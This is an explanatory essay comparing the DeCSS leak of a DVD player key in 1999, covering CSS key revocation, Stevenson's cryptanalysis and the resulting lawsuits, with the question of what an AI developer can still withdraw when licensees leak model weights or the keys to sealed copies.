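# DeCSS and leaked model weights: can a secret held by licensees be revoked?

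## Keys, copies and what it means to recall them

DeCSS is a computer program that removes the encryption from films on DVD. It appeared on the internet in 1999 and relied on a secret key from one licensed DVD player. The film studios and the electronics and computer industries had agreed on the encryption scheme, the Content Scramble System (CSS), about three years earlier. The leaked key could be revoked, although short accounts of the episode often say otherwise. Later discs left it out, so it did not open them, but DVDs remained easy to copy.

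Developers of AI models face a related problem. A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and some developers give copies of them to cloud companies, customers and public agencies, or build them into devices. If a copy leaks from a recipient, the developer will want to know what it can still withdraw. The DVD case is an obvious precedent because the owners of the DVD secrets had also given them to many companies they did not control. Whether it is a good precedent depends on whether a key leaked or the material it protects.

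### Encryption and keys

Encryption turns readable data, the plaintext, into unreadable data by means of a procedure, the cipher, and a secret value, the key. On its security blog AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, explains the difference with Caesar's cipher, which swaps each letter for the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The swapping is the cipher and the number of places is the key. With a key of 3, ATTACK becomes DWWDFN. A general who knows the number counts back three places and reads the order, and so does an enemy who has learned it. (Caesar's cipher has only twenty-five useful keys, so a patient enemy could simply try them all. A sound modern cipher has far too many for that.)

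The current draft of *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, defines a key as something that lets those who know it, and no one else, reverse a cryptographic operation. The definition does not require them to have a particular device or a signed contract. A key therefore works for anyone who learns it, even if a licence forbids the company holding it to pass it on.

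On a DVD the plaintext is the film, known in the trade as content. A player is the machine or program that decrypts the content and shows it. A licensee is a company, agency or device maker allowed by contract to hold a key or a copy; for DVDs this was typically a manufacturer of players. The keys come in layers, as the cryptographer Schneier explained in *DVD Encryption Broken* (1999), shortly after DeCSS appeared. A player holds a player key. Each disc carries about 400 copies of its disc key, each encrypted with a different player key. The player finds the copy that its key fits, recovers the disc key, and uses it to decrypt the title key, which decrypts the film files.

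So the player key decrypts only another key, not the film itself. Cloud companies store their customers' data in much the same way, using "wrapping keys" to encrypt the data keys, which encrypt the data. This is convenient because an owner can admit or exclude a key holder by changing a few bytes, without encrypting the whole film or database again.

### Revocation, rotation and recall

Suppose Caesar suspects that the enemy knows his number, and from the next year he uses 5 instead of 3. RETREAT becomes WJYWJFY, and an enemy who counts back three places gets TGVTGCV. Replacing a secret with a new one so that the old one stops being useful is called rotation. It doesn't protect last year's letters, because anyone who kept a copy of DWWDFN and knows the 3 can still decode it as ATTACK.

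Revocation means making a particular key, device or licensee unable to unlock anything further. Barker and Barker define it more narrowly, as a notice telling the affected parties to stop using a key earlier than planned. The notice may be an entry on a list of compromised keys or a message to everyone who shares the key. This works on parties who want to comply, such as a bank whose server checks the list and refuses the key. But a thief who has both the key and an encrypted file has no reason to check the list.

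The DVD industry could revoke a player key without its holder's cooperation. When it pressed new discs, it could leave out the copy of the disc key that the revoked player key would have decrypted, so the player key could not unlock those discs. But discs already in shops and homes still carry that copy, and the revoked key still opens them.

Both measures therefore affect only what happens afterwards. The NIST guidance states that a leaked encryption key exposes both past and future data encrypted with it. It tells organisations to stop encrypting with such a key at once, but allows them to keep decrypting old data with it under controlled conditions, because that data has no other key. AWS's key-management service has the same limit. Its manual, *Rotate Amazon KMS keys*, warns customers that rotating a wrapping key does not re-encrypt anything, change the data keys it encrypts or help if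 one of those data keys has leaked. The service keeps the old key material so that customers can still read their old files.

An owner can go further by re-encrypting its stored files under a new key and destroying the earlier versions. This works if the owner holds every copy of the earlier versions, but a studio that has sold a million discs does not hold them all.

Neither measure affects plaintext. Once somebody has decrypted a film and saved the result, it can be watched without a key, so revoking keys has no effect on it. The owner would then need a recall, which means ending the use of something that has already left its control. Car recalls work tolerably well because drivers want working brakes and a car is hard to duplicate. A person with a useful file may prefer to keep it, and can return or delete one copy while holding another. The law can add pressure, and Schneier granted that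 the studios' legal threats would slow the spread of the DVD tools, but he doubted that prosecuting the hackers would do anything about programs already in circulation.

### What model weights are, and three ways to give access to them

A trained AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs are good enough. Widely available software can then use them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 32 billion weights, which fill about 61 GiB (66 gigabytes) of memory on the chips that run it. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a security guide from the American research institute, describes the weights as both the core intellectual property of an AI system and its operating logic, and warns that a thief can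 use them to replicate the model. Anyone who has them in readable form, with suitable software and hardware, can run the model. As with a film, the original is expensive to make, but copying the finished file costs next to nothing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Most people who use a large commercial model never receive that file. They have hosted access, which means the weights stay on the operator's servers. The US telecommunications agency NTIA describes users as submitting inputs and receiving outputs without being able to reach the weights. Bengio and colleagues use "hosted access" more narrowly, for access through one particular application such as a chatbot, and count access through code separately. The difference hardly matters for revocation, because in both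 cases each use is a new request that the operator can refuse. The operator can also close an account, fix a fault for every user at once or switch the model off.

Customers who use a hosted model must send possibly confidential data to someone else's computers. Giving them the weights avoids this, but the developer loses control of the model. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) presents these as the two usual choices and studies schemes in between, which aim to let customers run a model locally without seeing the raw weights.

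One such middle way is the sealed copy, in which a licensee stores the weights encrypted and decrypts them only inside protected hardware. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format for the locking part of this idea. The software encrypts each block of weights with its own random key, then encrypts those keys under one master key. The developer can put the file on a public website, since it is useless without the master key. When a customer's computer loads the file, it first verifies a signature and checks the conditions of use in the file, then sends a description of itself to a key server. If the conditions hold, the server releases the master key and the computer decrypts the weights. In tests with Qwen3-32B, this raised the loading time from about 21 seconds to 108 and left the speed of the running model practically unchanged.

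The developer can revoke access by having the key server refuse the next request, unless the customer keeps the master key in a local file, which the format also allows. But after decryption, the weights sit in the computer's memory as plaintext. Zhu and colleagues designed their format to stop an adversary who has the file but not the keys, but by itself it does not stop a licensee who legitimately receives the key and then copies the decrypted weights out of memory. A fully sealed copy therefore needs protected hardware. It usually also needs attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which device and software are running, before the server releases a key.

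A readable copy of a model contains its weights in unencrypted form, so its holder can copy and run them without the owner's consent. Some developers publish readable copies on purpose, and Bengio and colleagues state that nobody can recall them. Websites that host models can take a file down, which deters casual users, but determined ones will find it rehosted elsewhere or on somebody's disk. The developer also can't make anyone install a corrected version. The same is true of a readable copy that leaks from a licensee, once it has spread.

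### A player key opens content, and weights are content

In 1999 Schneier argued that the DVD scheme would have failed even with a better cipher. A film has to be decrypted before anyone can watch it, so the key and the decrypted film must both be somewhere in the player, unprotected. Weights are similarly exposed, because a chip has to read them to calculate with them. Homomorphic encryption is a partial exception, since it allows calculation on data that stays encrypted, but Zhu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which a model of about 100 million weights, tiny by current standards, took several minutes for a single pass. Schneier conceded that secure hardware would fix the DVD scheme, but called tamperproof hardware "largely a myth". How secure a sealed copy of the weights is largely depends on how far that is still true.

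A leaked readable model resembles a copied film more than a leaked player key, because the weights are themselves the content, while a key only gives access to content. A player key works only with discs that carry an entry for it, so whoever presses the discs has some control over how long the key stays useful. Someone with a readable copy of the weights needs nothing more from the developer to run it, so the developer cannot stop it from running by withholding something.

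The key that unlocks an encrypted copy of the weights is a closer match to the player key. Like the player key, it is short (the master key in the CryptoTensors tests is 32 bytes long) and useless without the encrypted file, and the owner can replace it for later versions.

| What leaks | What its holder can do | What the owner can still change |
|---|---|---|
| A login for hosted access | Send requests and read the answers | Close the account, alter the model or switch it off |
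| A player key | Unlock every disc that has an entry for it | Leave the entry off discs pressed later |
| The secret that unlocks a sealed copy | Decrypt that copy, given the encrypted file as well | Lock later versions with a different secret |
| A film without encryption | Watch it and copy it | Nothing about the copy itself |
| Readable weights | Run, alter and copy the model | Nothing about the copy itself |

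The player key only partly matches the sealed copy's secret. Schneier called the player key a global secret because anyone who obtained one could decrypt every DVD, or more precisely every disc with an entry for that key. A developer can give each licensee's copy a different secret, so that one leak opens one model. Barker and Barker recommend this kind of design in general, so that losing a single key exposes as little data as possible. The leak of a player key therefore exposed more than the leak of a model is likely to, although it left the owner with more options afterwards.

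The comparison with a film has its own limits. A copied film stays the same, but anyone who holds a readable model can ask it new questions, retrain it and remove its developer's safeguards. Running a large model also takes expensive hardware, while playing a pirated film does not. Neither difference lets the owner recall the copy, but both affect how much harm it can do and who would find it useful.

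The DVD industry dropped the leaked key from new discs, but what could it not undo after 1999? And which parts of that apply to model weights, given that a licensee may leak either the key to an encrypted copy or the model itself?

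## How DVD players shared the keys to every disc

Video cassettes lose quality with each generation of copying, which gave film studios some protection against home copying. Digital copies do not degrade, so the studios refused to put their films on DVD without copy protection. In 1996 two Japanese electronics companies, Matsushita and Toshiba, offered them CSS. The makers of players and computers wanted protection that added little to the cost of their products, according to the United States District Court, Northern District of California's *Memorandum & Order* (2009), a ruling on DVD-copying software. The system was also supposed to let any disc play on any player.

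Because a disc pressed in 1997 had to work in players built years later, including those from companies that had not yet taken a licence, the developers of CSS fixed a stock of player keys at the start and handed them out as companies joined. Hoy (1999), in *Declaration of John J. Hoy*, put the number of keys at about 400. Hoy was president of the DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed CSS, and he made this sworn statement for a lawsuit against people who had posted DeCSS online. Touretzky (2001), a Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist and a witness for the other side, gave the number as 409 in *Declaration of David S. Touretzky in Support of Motion for Summary Judgement*. He also explained step by step how a player opens a disc.

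### From the drive to the film

In a computer, the disc drive and the player program are separate, and the drive stays locked until the program passes a check. The two exchange encrypted messages, starting from one of 32 keys, to show that the program can carry out the secret procedure. The California court likened this to a secret handshake. It is a weak form of identification because any program whose author has learned the handshake can pass. The drive also can't detect whether a different program has taken over after a licensed one unlocked it.

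After the handshake, the drive and the program share a session key. The drive encrypts the disc's keys with it before sending them to the program, so that nobody can read them off the computer's wiring.

The player next has to recover the disc key from one of its 409 encrypted copies. *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, 1999) describes a player as carrying a small set of player keys and trying them on each new disc. Touretzky explained that the player keys are stored in a chip or, in disguised form, in a program, and that the disc holds only the encrypted copies of the disc key. Court papers often call the player keys "master keys", and Hoy wrote, less exactly, that every disc contains a file of them. A CSS key is five bytes long, so the 409 entries take up about two kilobytes, a negligible share of a disc that holds several gigabytes.

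The player uses the disc key to decrypt the title keys, one for each film file. It then generates a long stream of seemingly random bits from a title key and subtracts it from the encrypted file. This leaves an ordinary video file in the public MPEG format, which many other programs can play or copy.

Schneier said he didn't know why the keys were so short. Hoy (2000), in *Reply Decl. of John J. Hoy*, a second sworn statement in the same lawsuit, said the reason was that the United States and other countries prohibited the export of anything longer than 40 bits, or five bytes. The designers' specifications, which the California court quoted, set the limited goal of stopping "casual users" from copying and stated that the security of CSS depended on the secrecy of its keys and algorithms.

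### One player and two discs

Simple addition can stand in for the CSS cipher: a number is encrypted by adding the key to it and decrypted by subtracting the key. Suppose there are only four player keys, and a studio releases a film with disc key 30 and title key 8. It adds 30 to each player key and puts the four results on the disc. It also adds the disc key to the title key and stores the sum, 38.

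| Player key | Who holds it | Entry on the first disc (disc key 30) | Entry on the later disc (disc key 52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Company A | 34 | 56 |
| 7 | Company B | 37 | none |
| 11 | Company C | 41 | 63 |
| 15 | Nobody yet | 45 | 67 |

A player from Company B reads its entry, 37, and subtracts its key, 7, to get the disc key, 30. It then subtracts 30 from 38 to get the title key, 8, which it uses to decrypt the film.

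Then B's key leaks. For its next film, the studio chooses the disc key 52 and the title key 6, which it stores as 58, and it leaves out the entry for B. A player from Company A still works, because 56 minus 4 is 52, and 58 minus 52 is 6. B's player has no entry to use. If it subtracts its key, 7, from A's entry, it gets 49 as the disc key and 9 as the title key, and the film comes out as noise. A pirate's program using the stolen 7 fails in the same way. Both can still open the first disc, because the 37 on it can't be removed.

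Company B can help its customers by sending them a new version of its player with the spare key, 15, which opens both discs. The replacement has to come from the original stock because a key created later would have no entry on the first disc. The size of the stock therefore limits how many keys the industry can replace this way.

(Addition has a fault that a good cipher avoids. Anyone who knows a disc key can subtract it from the other entries and learn everybody's player key. The CSS cipher proved to have a similar weakness, which Stevenson found within a month of the release of DeCSS.)

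### The licence

A company that wanted to make DVD players, drives or discs needed a CSS licence. Matsushita began granting them around the end of October 1996, and the studios brought the first DVDs to market in early 1997. The three industries formed the DVD Copy Control Association to take over licensing. It hired its first staff in September 1999 and became the sole licensor that December. The key leaked during this handover. Hoy became the association's president on 1 October, five days before the release of DeCSS.

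The licence was cheap. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*, the federal judgment in the studios' New York lawsuit over DeCSS, Kaplan (2000) found that licensees paid no royalties, only an administrative fee of one million yen (then about $9,200) for each product category they chose. RealNetworks, a media software company from Seattle, paid about $30,000 for its licence in 2007. By 2009 more than 300 companies had taken one. By August 2000 the studios had released over 4,000 films on DVD in the United States and were adding more than 40 a month, and over five million American households owned a player.

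In return, the association mainly asked for secrecy. The licence, which Hoy attached to his second statement, required each company to keep the algorithms and keys in a locked safe, in a secure room where authorised employees signed in and out. The company could show the keys to at most three employees for each product category. It could replace one of the three only if that person died, suffered a long-term disability, left the company or moved to unrelated work. A material breach of these rules cost $1 million, although a court could reduce the sum if the company had reported the breach promptly. A company with a proper compliance programme owed nothing for an accidental breach that did no material harm to the security of CSS.

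These rules protected the key while it was in the company's safe, but the company then built the same key into every copy of the player it sold to the public. The licence therefore also required makers of software players to obscure the secret parts well enough to frustrate anyone looking for them, and the association supplied examples of suitable methods. If a maker failed to do this, the association or a studio could ask a court to stop it from selling the product.

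The contract let the licensor respond to a leak by changing the specifications. Licensees had to adopt an ordinary change within eighteen months. For an emergency change that needed no major redesign, the presumed limit was sixty days. But each product only had to comply with the specifications in force when it was built, so a change applied only to players built afterwards. A company that lost its licence had thirty days to return or destroy the secret documents, but nothing in that clause removed the keys from players it had already sold.

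### The cost of revoking a shared key

There were millions of DVD players and only about 400 keys, so Schneier's statement that every player had its own unique key can't be literally true. According to Hoy, each licensee received a set of keys that no other licensee had. Touretzky added that different products got different keys, so that the studios could drop one product without the others. The studios therefore couldn't revoke anything smaller than a whole product line. If all 409 keys had been in use and the American households with DVD players in 2000 had been spread evenly among them, each key would have served more than 12,000 households, though the key for a popular player would have served many more.

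Revoking a key affects those households and the pirates alike, because a disc can't distinguish the key in a paid-for player from a copy in a pirate's program. Honest owners find that new films don't play. If the player is a program, its maker can offer a new version, and owners who hear about it can install it. A key in a chip is harder to change. The owner may have to send the player back or buy another, and is likely to blame the studio or the manufacturer.

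Pirates have an easier time because they still have the old discs and can look for a key in another product, or buy the new film and wait for somebody else to find one. The studio has to weigh a definite loss to its customers against what may be only a brief inconvenience to pirates. The choice would be easy if each machine had its own key, but CSS would then have needed an entry on each disc for every player. At five bytes each, entries for five million players would take up 25 megabytes, which a DVD could hold, but the list would also have to include every player that might be built in future. Later systems for high-definition discs found a more compact way to address individual players.

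Player manufacturers seem to have worried about revocation too. The licence let them go to court over violations of a rule headed "Non alteration of the Secured Disc Key Set". The set is presumably the list of encrypted disc keys. If so, the rule prevented any single studio or pressing plant from shutting out a company's players, and only the industry as a whole could decide on revocation.

A developer that puts the same model decryption key in every unit of a device would face a similar choice. Revoking the key would cut off every unit, including those owned by customers who had done nothing wrong.

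### How the key in Xing's player got out

In 1999 no licensed DVD player existed for Linux, a free operating system, and some Linux users who wanted to write their own met on a mailing list called LiViD. In July a member asked why nobody had extracted the decryption code from the existing Windows players, and named four of them, including XingDVD from Xing Technology, a subsidiary of RealNetworks. That same month, another person argued on the discussion site Slashdot that the secrecy of DVD decoding had been doomed since the first software player came out, and that the industry should have kept all decoding in hardware. Both messages turned out to be fairly good predictions, and Hoy later submitted them to the court as evidence that these people knew they were doing something wrong.

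By then, an unknown person had posted the procedure for the drive's handshake, and Derek Fawcus, a programmer in contact with the LiViD group, had rewritten it in a common programming language. The decryption procedure and a working player key were still missing.

Kaplan found that Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by their pseudonyms obtained the keys in late September 1999. They reverse engineered a licensed player, working out how it functioned from the finished product. Kaplan based this on Johansen's testimony, which is more specific about who did what. In the *Transcript of Trial* (United States District Court, Southern District of New York, 2000), Johansen identified the product as Xing's player and credited the work to a German he knew as "Ham". About three days after they agreed on the plan, Ham sent him the algorithm, told him where in the program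 he had found it, and supplied a single player key. Johansen then took the player apart himself to see that part of the program. He testified that neither of them had found this difficult.

*The Truth about the DVD Hack* (Kersey, 1999) had already reprinted an account in November 1999, in a message that apparently came from Johansen's group, Masters of Reverse Engineering, and a rival group named Drink or Die. The message also credited the anonymous German, and it complained about newspapers that credited Johansen with cracking the DVD. It added that a member of Drink or Die had broken CSS at the same time without sharing information with the German. Kersey warned that nobody had confirmed the message, and the groups had an interest in dividing up the credit. Still, it agrees with the sworn testimony about Ham, and Drink or Die did release its own program, Speed Ripper, about two weeks before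 DeCSS. According to the *Informal DeCSS History Timeline*, a list of events with links to the original messages, Fawcus reported on 2 October that Speed Ripper used the same player key as the code he had received from Johansen's side. If the groups worked separately, both probably took the key from Xing's player.

Accounts differ more on why the key came from that player. Early press reports blamed Xing. The Register's *RealNetworks subsidiary's gaffe led to DVD crack* reported that the company had failed to protect its key, as all licensees were required to do. Linux Today's *The DVD Hack* quoted an explanation that the other Windows players had encrypted their keys and Xing had not, "because of an oversight". CDRinfo's *Why the DVD Hack Was a Cinch* made much the same claim. All three reports go back to the magazine Wired, so they are not independent, and The Register's version attributes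 the explanation to the hackers.

Hoy first stated "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the witness has not seen himself, that somebody had hacked or improperly reverse engineered Xing's software. He complained that Xing's terms of use forbade this, but did not accuse Xing of carelessness. The association had reason to prefer this account, because its case depended on having guarded its secrets properly and on the defendants having obtained them improperly. Kaplan's finding about the reverse engineering does not settle whether Xing had encrypted the key.

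The two accounts are compatible, and the difference matters less than the press made it seem. An unencrypted key would explain why Xing's player was broken first, but it wouldn't show that the others were safe. A software player can only disguise its key, and Schneier thought this would delay hackers by no more than a couple of weeks. He may have slightly underestimated the disguises, given that DVD players had been on sale for more than two years. But the industry needed every software licensee to keep the key hidden for as long as people bought DVDs.

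Sources also disagree about how many player keys DeCSS contained. The Register reported that the hackers claimed to have found more than 170 other player keys and that DeCSS used them all. Hoy tested the version of DeCSS released on 6 October. He first confirmed that it could copy a film to a computer and that the copy would play. When he blanked out the entry for Xing's key in the computer's memory and left the others, the copy would not play. When he restored Xing's entry and blanked out all the rest, it played again. He concluded that the program contained only Xing's key. His test is better evidence than the newspaper report, and it fits Johansen's testimony that Ham had sent him one key. The hackers may still have had the other keys by the time The Register's article appeared in early November, because Stevenson had by then published his method for deriving them from a known key.

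### DeCSS and its source code

Johansen put DeCSS on his website and announced it to the LiViD list on 6 October 1999. An expert witness for the studios later used it to decrypt a shop-bought copy of *Sleepless in Seattle* and store the film on a hard disk in 20 to 45 minutes. DeCSS ran on Windows. Johansen said that he had wanted a player for Linux, but that Linux could not yet read the file system on DVDs properly. Kaplan noted that others had raised substantial questions about this story.

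Johansen had studied an earlier program for copying DVDs, called DVD Rip, which needed no key of its own. It let Xing's player decrypt the film and then copied the result from the computer's memory. Revoking Xing's key would have stopped DVD Rip from copying new discs only until it worked with another licensed player. DeCSS was more useful to programmers because it could decrypt a disc without a licensed player.

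At first the group published only the finished program and not its source code, the version that people can read and change, which angered some Linux users. Johansen told the United States District Court for the Southern District of New York that the source code contained Xing's key, and that if the code became public, the industry would revoke the key. New films would then not play on Xing's player or on the Linux player that he and his friends hoped to build. The group had sent the code to Fawcus, who was supposed to rewrite it so that it didn't need Xing's key before making it public. The prospect of revocation thus somewhat deterred the people who had taken the key, who expected revocation to work and had a use for the key themselves.

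On 25 October somebody posted source code for CSS decryption to the LiViD list, and Hoy recognised Xing's key in it. In his first statement Hoy named Johansen as the person who published the code, but in his second he called the posting anonymous. The *Informal DeCSS History Timeline* reports that the code appeared by accident on Johansen's site as early as 6 October, but Johansen testified that he had not put it there. Anyone on the internet could now get a key that the licence allowed only three employees to see. Once the studios dropped that key from new discs, players that relied on it could not play new films, as Touretzky told the California court in 2001.

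## Why dropping the leaked key did not restore the protection

The only evidence that the studios withdrew Xing's key is three sentences that Touretzky wrote in November 2001 for Andrew Bunner, a defendant in the DVD Copy Control Association's California lawsuit. He named no studio, disc or date. Neither the studios nor the association seems to have confirmed the withdrawal publicly, and Hoy, who described the leak at length in January 2000, did not mention it.

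Touretzky's statement that new discs no longer supported Xing's key is probably true. He made it under penalty of perjury, and the association could have refuted it by playing a new disc on Xing's player. CSS allowed keys to be withdrawn this way, and Johansen's group had expected it to happen. The statement also did little to help Bunner's side, though it may have made the key harder to describe as a valuable secret, since its owners had abandoned it.

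The accounts that seem to contradict Touretzky are less specific. *Was HD DVD Copy Protection Broken?*, a news report about a later disc format, repeats the common but incorrect claim that CSS had no means of revoking keys. Coleman, in the student paper *Digital Rights Management Systems and Key Revocation*, describes the mechanism correctly but calls it useful only in theory, and does not discuss whether the studios ever used it. Anyone with an old copy of XingDVD and a few discs from 2001 could still check whether they did.

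If the studios did drop the key, the original DeCSS must have failed on the new discs, because Xing's key was the only one it had. But people kept copying both old and new DVDs.

### Discs and films already in circulation

Dropping Xing's key did not protect discs the studios had already sold. The studios could leave Xing's entry off the next pressing of an old film, but a pirate needed only one disc from an earlier pressing.

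Dropping the key had even less effect on films that somebody had already decrypted, although in 2000 their size still limited their spread. Kaplan found that a decrypted film took up 4.3 to 6 gigabytes or more, which was too much for most home internet connections. A free program called DivX could shrink it to about 650 megabytes, small enough to fit on a blank CD that cost about a dollar. The studios' expert needed 10 to 20 hours to match the sound to the picture again, but only the first copier had to do this work, since anyone who copied the result got a finished film.

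The same expert then found a stranger in an internet chat room who swapped a copy of *The Matrix* for his copy of *Sleepless in Seattle*. The exchange took about six hours and needed little attention. An investigator for the studios' trade association downloaded five to ten more films that came from DVDs.

The studios conceded that they had no direct evidence of anyone decrypting a particular film with DeCSS and sending it over the internet. Kaplan gave this little weight, because advertisements for decrypted films had first appeared in large numbers just after the release of DeCSS. The timing suggests a connection, though other copying programs were also available. The studios' chances of recalling a copy were the same whichever program had made it.

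### How one leaked key exposed the others

Dropping Xing's key could still have protected new films if the other player keys had stayed secret. They did not, because the CSS cipher was weak. Frank Stevenson, a programmer at the Oslo computer games company Funcom, showed this weakness. Cryptography was his hobby, and he chose CSS as an exercise, following Schneier's advice to students to practise on newly published ciphers.

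Stevenson told Kaplan's court in July 2000 that when he joined the LiViD mailing list, only one player key was publicly known, and it did not open *The Matrix*. That key was almost certainly Xing's. He didn't explain why it failed, but the studios can't have removed it in response to the leak, because the film had come out on DVD in the United States before the release of DeCSS. Perhaps the disc never had a working entry for that key. (A Norwegian appeal court later found that Johansen had tested DeCSS on *The Matrix* and saved about 200 megabytes of it. The two men may have had different pressings.)

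Whatever the reason, the leaked key did not work on Stevenson's disc, just as it would not have worked on a disc made after a successful revocation. He found a way around this in three days and thought a more capable person might have been quicker.

Stevenson published three results on the mailing list in late October 1999. The first made it possible, at least in principle, to decrypt a film from its encrypted files alone. The second let somebody with one player key work out others. In that message, which Hoy quoted, Stevenson wrote that a competent programmer could derive all 400 or so in 5 to 10 minutes on an ordinary PC. The third made it possible to open a disc without knowing any player key.

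The second result defeats revocation, as the earlier addition example shows. Suppose a pirate knows Company B's key, 7, and owns the first disc. B's entry on that disc is 37, so the disc key is 30. The other entries are 34, 41 and 45. Subtracting 30 from each gives 4, 11 and 15, which are Company A's key, Company C's key and the spare. The studio leaves B's entry off the later disc, but the pirate can subtract A's key, 4, from A's entry, 56, to get the new disc key, 52. The pirate also has the spare key, which was supposed to rescue B's customers. With CSS the calculation took some minutes of computing instead of a subtraction, but a pirate could use old discs to get the keys to new ones in much the same way.

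It is less certain whether anybody used Stevenson's method to obtain the other keys. He testified that a fuller list of player keys appeared on the mailing list a few days after his message, and he believed that his work had led to it. Under cross-examination he admitted that he couldn't know, because he had not derived the keys himself. Touretzky stated that people had recovered all the player keys in 1999, whereas The Register reported in early November that the hackers claimed just over 170. Revoking even that many would have disabled a large share of the players that people owned.

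Coleman concludes that the studios would have had to revoke every exposed key to shut out the pirates, and that no existing player could then have played a new disc.

Even this would not have worked because, by Stevenson's third result, a program can recover the disc key from the disc itself, whichever entries the studio has left out. By 2001, according to Touretzky, newer programs such as VobDec no longer used player keys. They worked out the title key directly, which took a modern computer less than a minute.

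### Short keys and a poor cipher

A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. With a sound cipher, an attacker has no faster method than trying them one by one. Stevenson reported in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* that he could recover a disc key in about 2^25 steps, or 34 million, which is 1/32,768 of the work. The attack took less than 18 seconds on a PC with a 450 MHz processor.

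At the same rate, trying all 2^40 keys would have taken 18 × 32,768 seconds, or nearly seven days. This is a rough estimate, since a step in one search may take longer than a step in the other, but it shows that the short key was a problem as well as the cipher's flaws. A perfect cipher with 40-bit keys would have delayed a pirate for days instead of seconds. That is little protection for a popular film, and a pirate who used the time to find a player key could then open many discs with it. Before he published his analysis, Stevenson learned by email that other people had already found keys by exhaustive search.

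Stevenson agreed with Hoy that export rules explained the short keys, but pointed out that the cipher was much weaker than the rules required. The designers were allowed 40 bits and got about 25 bits of security, at least against this attack. They had also kept the cipher secret, so outside experts could not warn them. Hoy complained that David Wagner, a cryptographer who testified for the defendants, had never reported the weaknesses to the association, and said the association would welcome research into DVD security. Wagner would have struggled to do such research lawfully in 1998, because the licence forbade anyone who had the specifications to reveal them.

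Once the flaws were public, the industry could not simply replace the cipher. Existing players could decrypt only CSS, so a film encrypted with anything else would not have played on them. Nor could the studios easily add a second layer. Stevenson testified that he had found a website describing plans for extra protection on DVDs meant for aircraft, where passengers saw films before their release for home viewing. He concluded that the proposed measures would not stop anyone from decrypting the discs. (Kaplan accepted this only as evidence of what Stevenson had done and why, since he knew about the plans only from the internet.)

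### Trying to recall DeCSS through the courts

The industry had no technical remedy, so it tried to stop the program from circulating. In the autumn of 1999, the studios' trade association sent letters to the operators of websites that offered DeCSS. Some took it down, but others refused, and by January 2000 the industry was suing in two American courts on different legal grounds.

In New York, eight studios sued Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600* and had offered DeCSS on its website since November. They relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 federal law that forbids distributing tools for breaking copy protection. On 20 January 2000 Kaplan issued a preliminary injunction, which barred Corley from posting the program until the trial. He complied, but kept linking to other sites that had it and urged his readers to make more copies. By July his list contained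 nearly 500 links.

Corley's side argued that an injunction was now futile because DeCSS was all over the internet, and compared issuing one to locking the barn door after the horse is gone. Kaplan admitted he was troubled that an injunction might be futile, but he reasoned that accepting the argument would encourage anyone facing an injunction to get as many other people as possible to break the law first. A court could order a man not to burn a pasture even if a wildfire was already approaching it. The studios only had to show that Corley's own conduct could harm them, and it could, because someone without DeCSS might get it from his website.

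In August 2000, Judge Lewis Kaplan permanently banned Corley from posting DeCSS or linking to it. Because a ban on links could discourage people from linking to lawful pages, he limited liability to people who know the unlawful program is on the other site and link to it in order to spread it. He thought the ban would help most with foreign websites, which American courts might not be able to reach. If the courts could not remove a copy abroad, they could at least stop an American magazine from directing people to it. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2001.

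Damages were of little help to the studios. The law allowed up to $2,500 for each offer of DeCSS, but Kaplan saw no clear way to count offers on the internet, and he thought the studios' actual losses would be almost impossible to prove.

In California, the DVD Copy Control Association argued that DeCSS contained its trade secrets. It asked only for an order to stop the publication, not for money, according to the Supreme Court of California's *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003). In January 2000 the trial court barred Bunner and other defendants from posting the program, the keys or the algorithms, but refused to ban links because it considered that too broad and burdensome. The court held that publication on the internet had not yet destroyed the trade secrets, and feared that without an order the association would surely lose its right to protect them.

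Bunner's appeal took four years to resolve. The Court of Appeal first overturned the order as a violation of free speech. In August 2003 the Supreme Court of California disagreed. It accepted that computer code is a form of speech, but held that a court may still forbid someone to publish a stolen trade secret. It had assumed that the trial court was right to treat the information as a trade secret, and sent that question back to the Court of Appeal. The association dropped the lawsuit in January 2004, but the Court of Appeal still ruled the following month. It overturned the order again because it found no evidence that the information had still been secret when the trial court issued the order, since so many websites had already published it.

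The two cases turned out differently because the laws protect different things. A trade secret loses its protection once enough people know it, even if the first person to reveal it did wrong, but the federal law forbids distributing a circumvention tool no matter how many people already have it. A company acting against a leaked file therefore has a stronger position if its claim does not depend on secrecy. If the claim does depend on secrecy, the company must act quickly. The California order came about three and a half months after the release of DeCSS, which was too late.

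Norwegian prosecutors pursued Jon Johansen, who had published DeCSS. Police searched his home in January 2000, and the economic crime unit charged him under a law against breaking into other people's data, which carried a maximum penalty of two years in prison. An Oslo court acquitted him in January 2003, ruling that someone who has lawfully bought a film on DVD is entitled to access it, even in a way the producer did not intend. The prosecutors appealed, but the appeal court also acquitted him in December 2003. It found that another member of the group, known as "the nomad", had extracted the decryption code from Xing's player, where the keys were more or less openly accessible. The prosecutors dropped the case in January 2004. A conviction would not have removed the copies of DeCSS that had by then been on other people's computers for four years.

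### What stayed available

In September 2001, about a year after the permanent ban in New York, Touretzky tested how easily he could find css-auth, a Linux program that, like DeCSS, uses Xing's key. Google returned 830 results. The first 20 led to 18 different websites. Nine had a working copy, and another eight linked to copies elsewhere. He then tried ten results much further down the list, and six of those sites had it too. The copies were in at least a dozen countries, including Norway and New Zealand. He had kept one on his own university page since December 1999.

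The lawsuits also made the program famous. Touretzky ran an online gallery of ways to express the decryption procedure, and after he testified in the New York trial, strangers sent him more. One set the procedure to music and another wrote it as a haiku of 456 stanzas. In January 2001, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a seven-line decryption program and used it to play part of *The Matrix* to an audience. In April, the *Wall Street Journal* printed Xing's key in verse. Kaplan had agreed that program code and a plain English description can convey the same ideas, but the studios had asked him to ban only the code.

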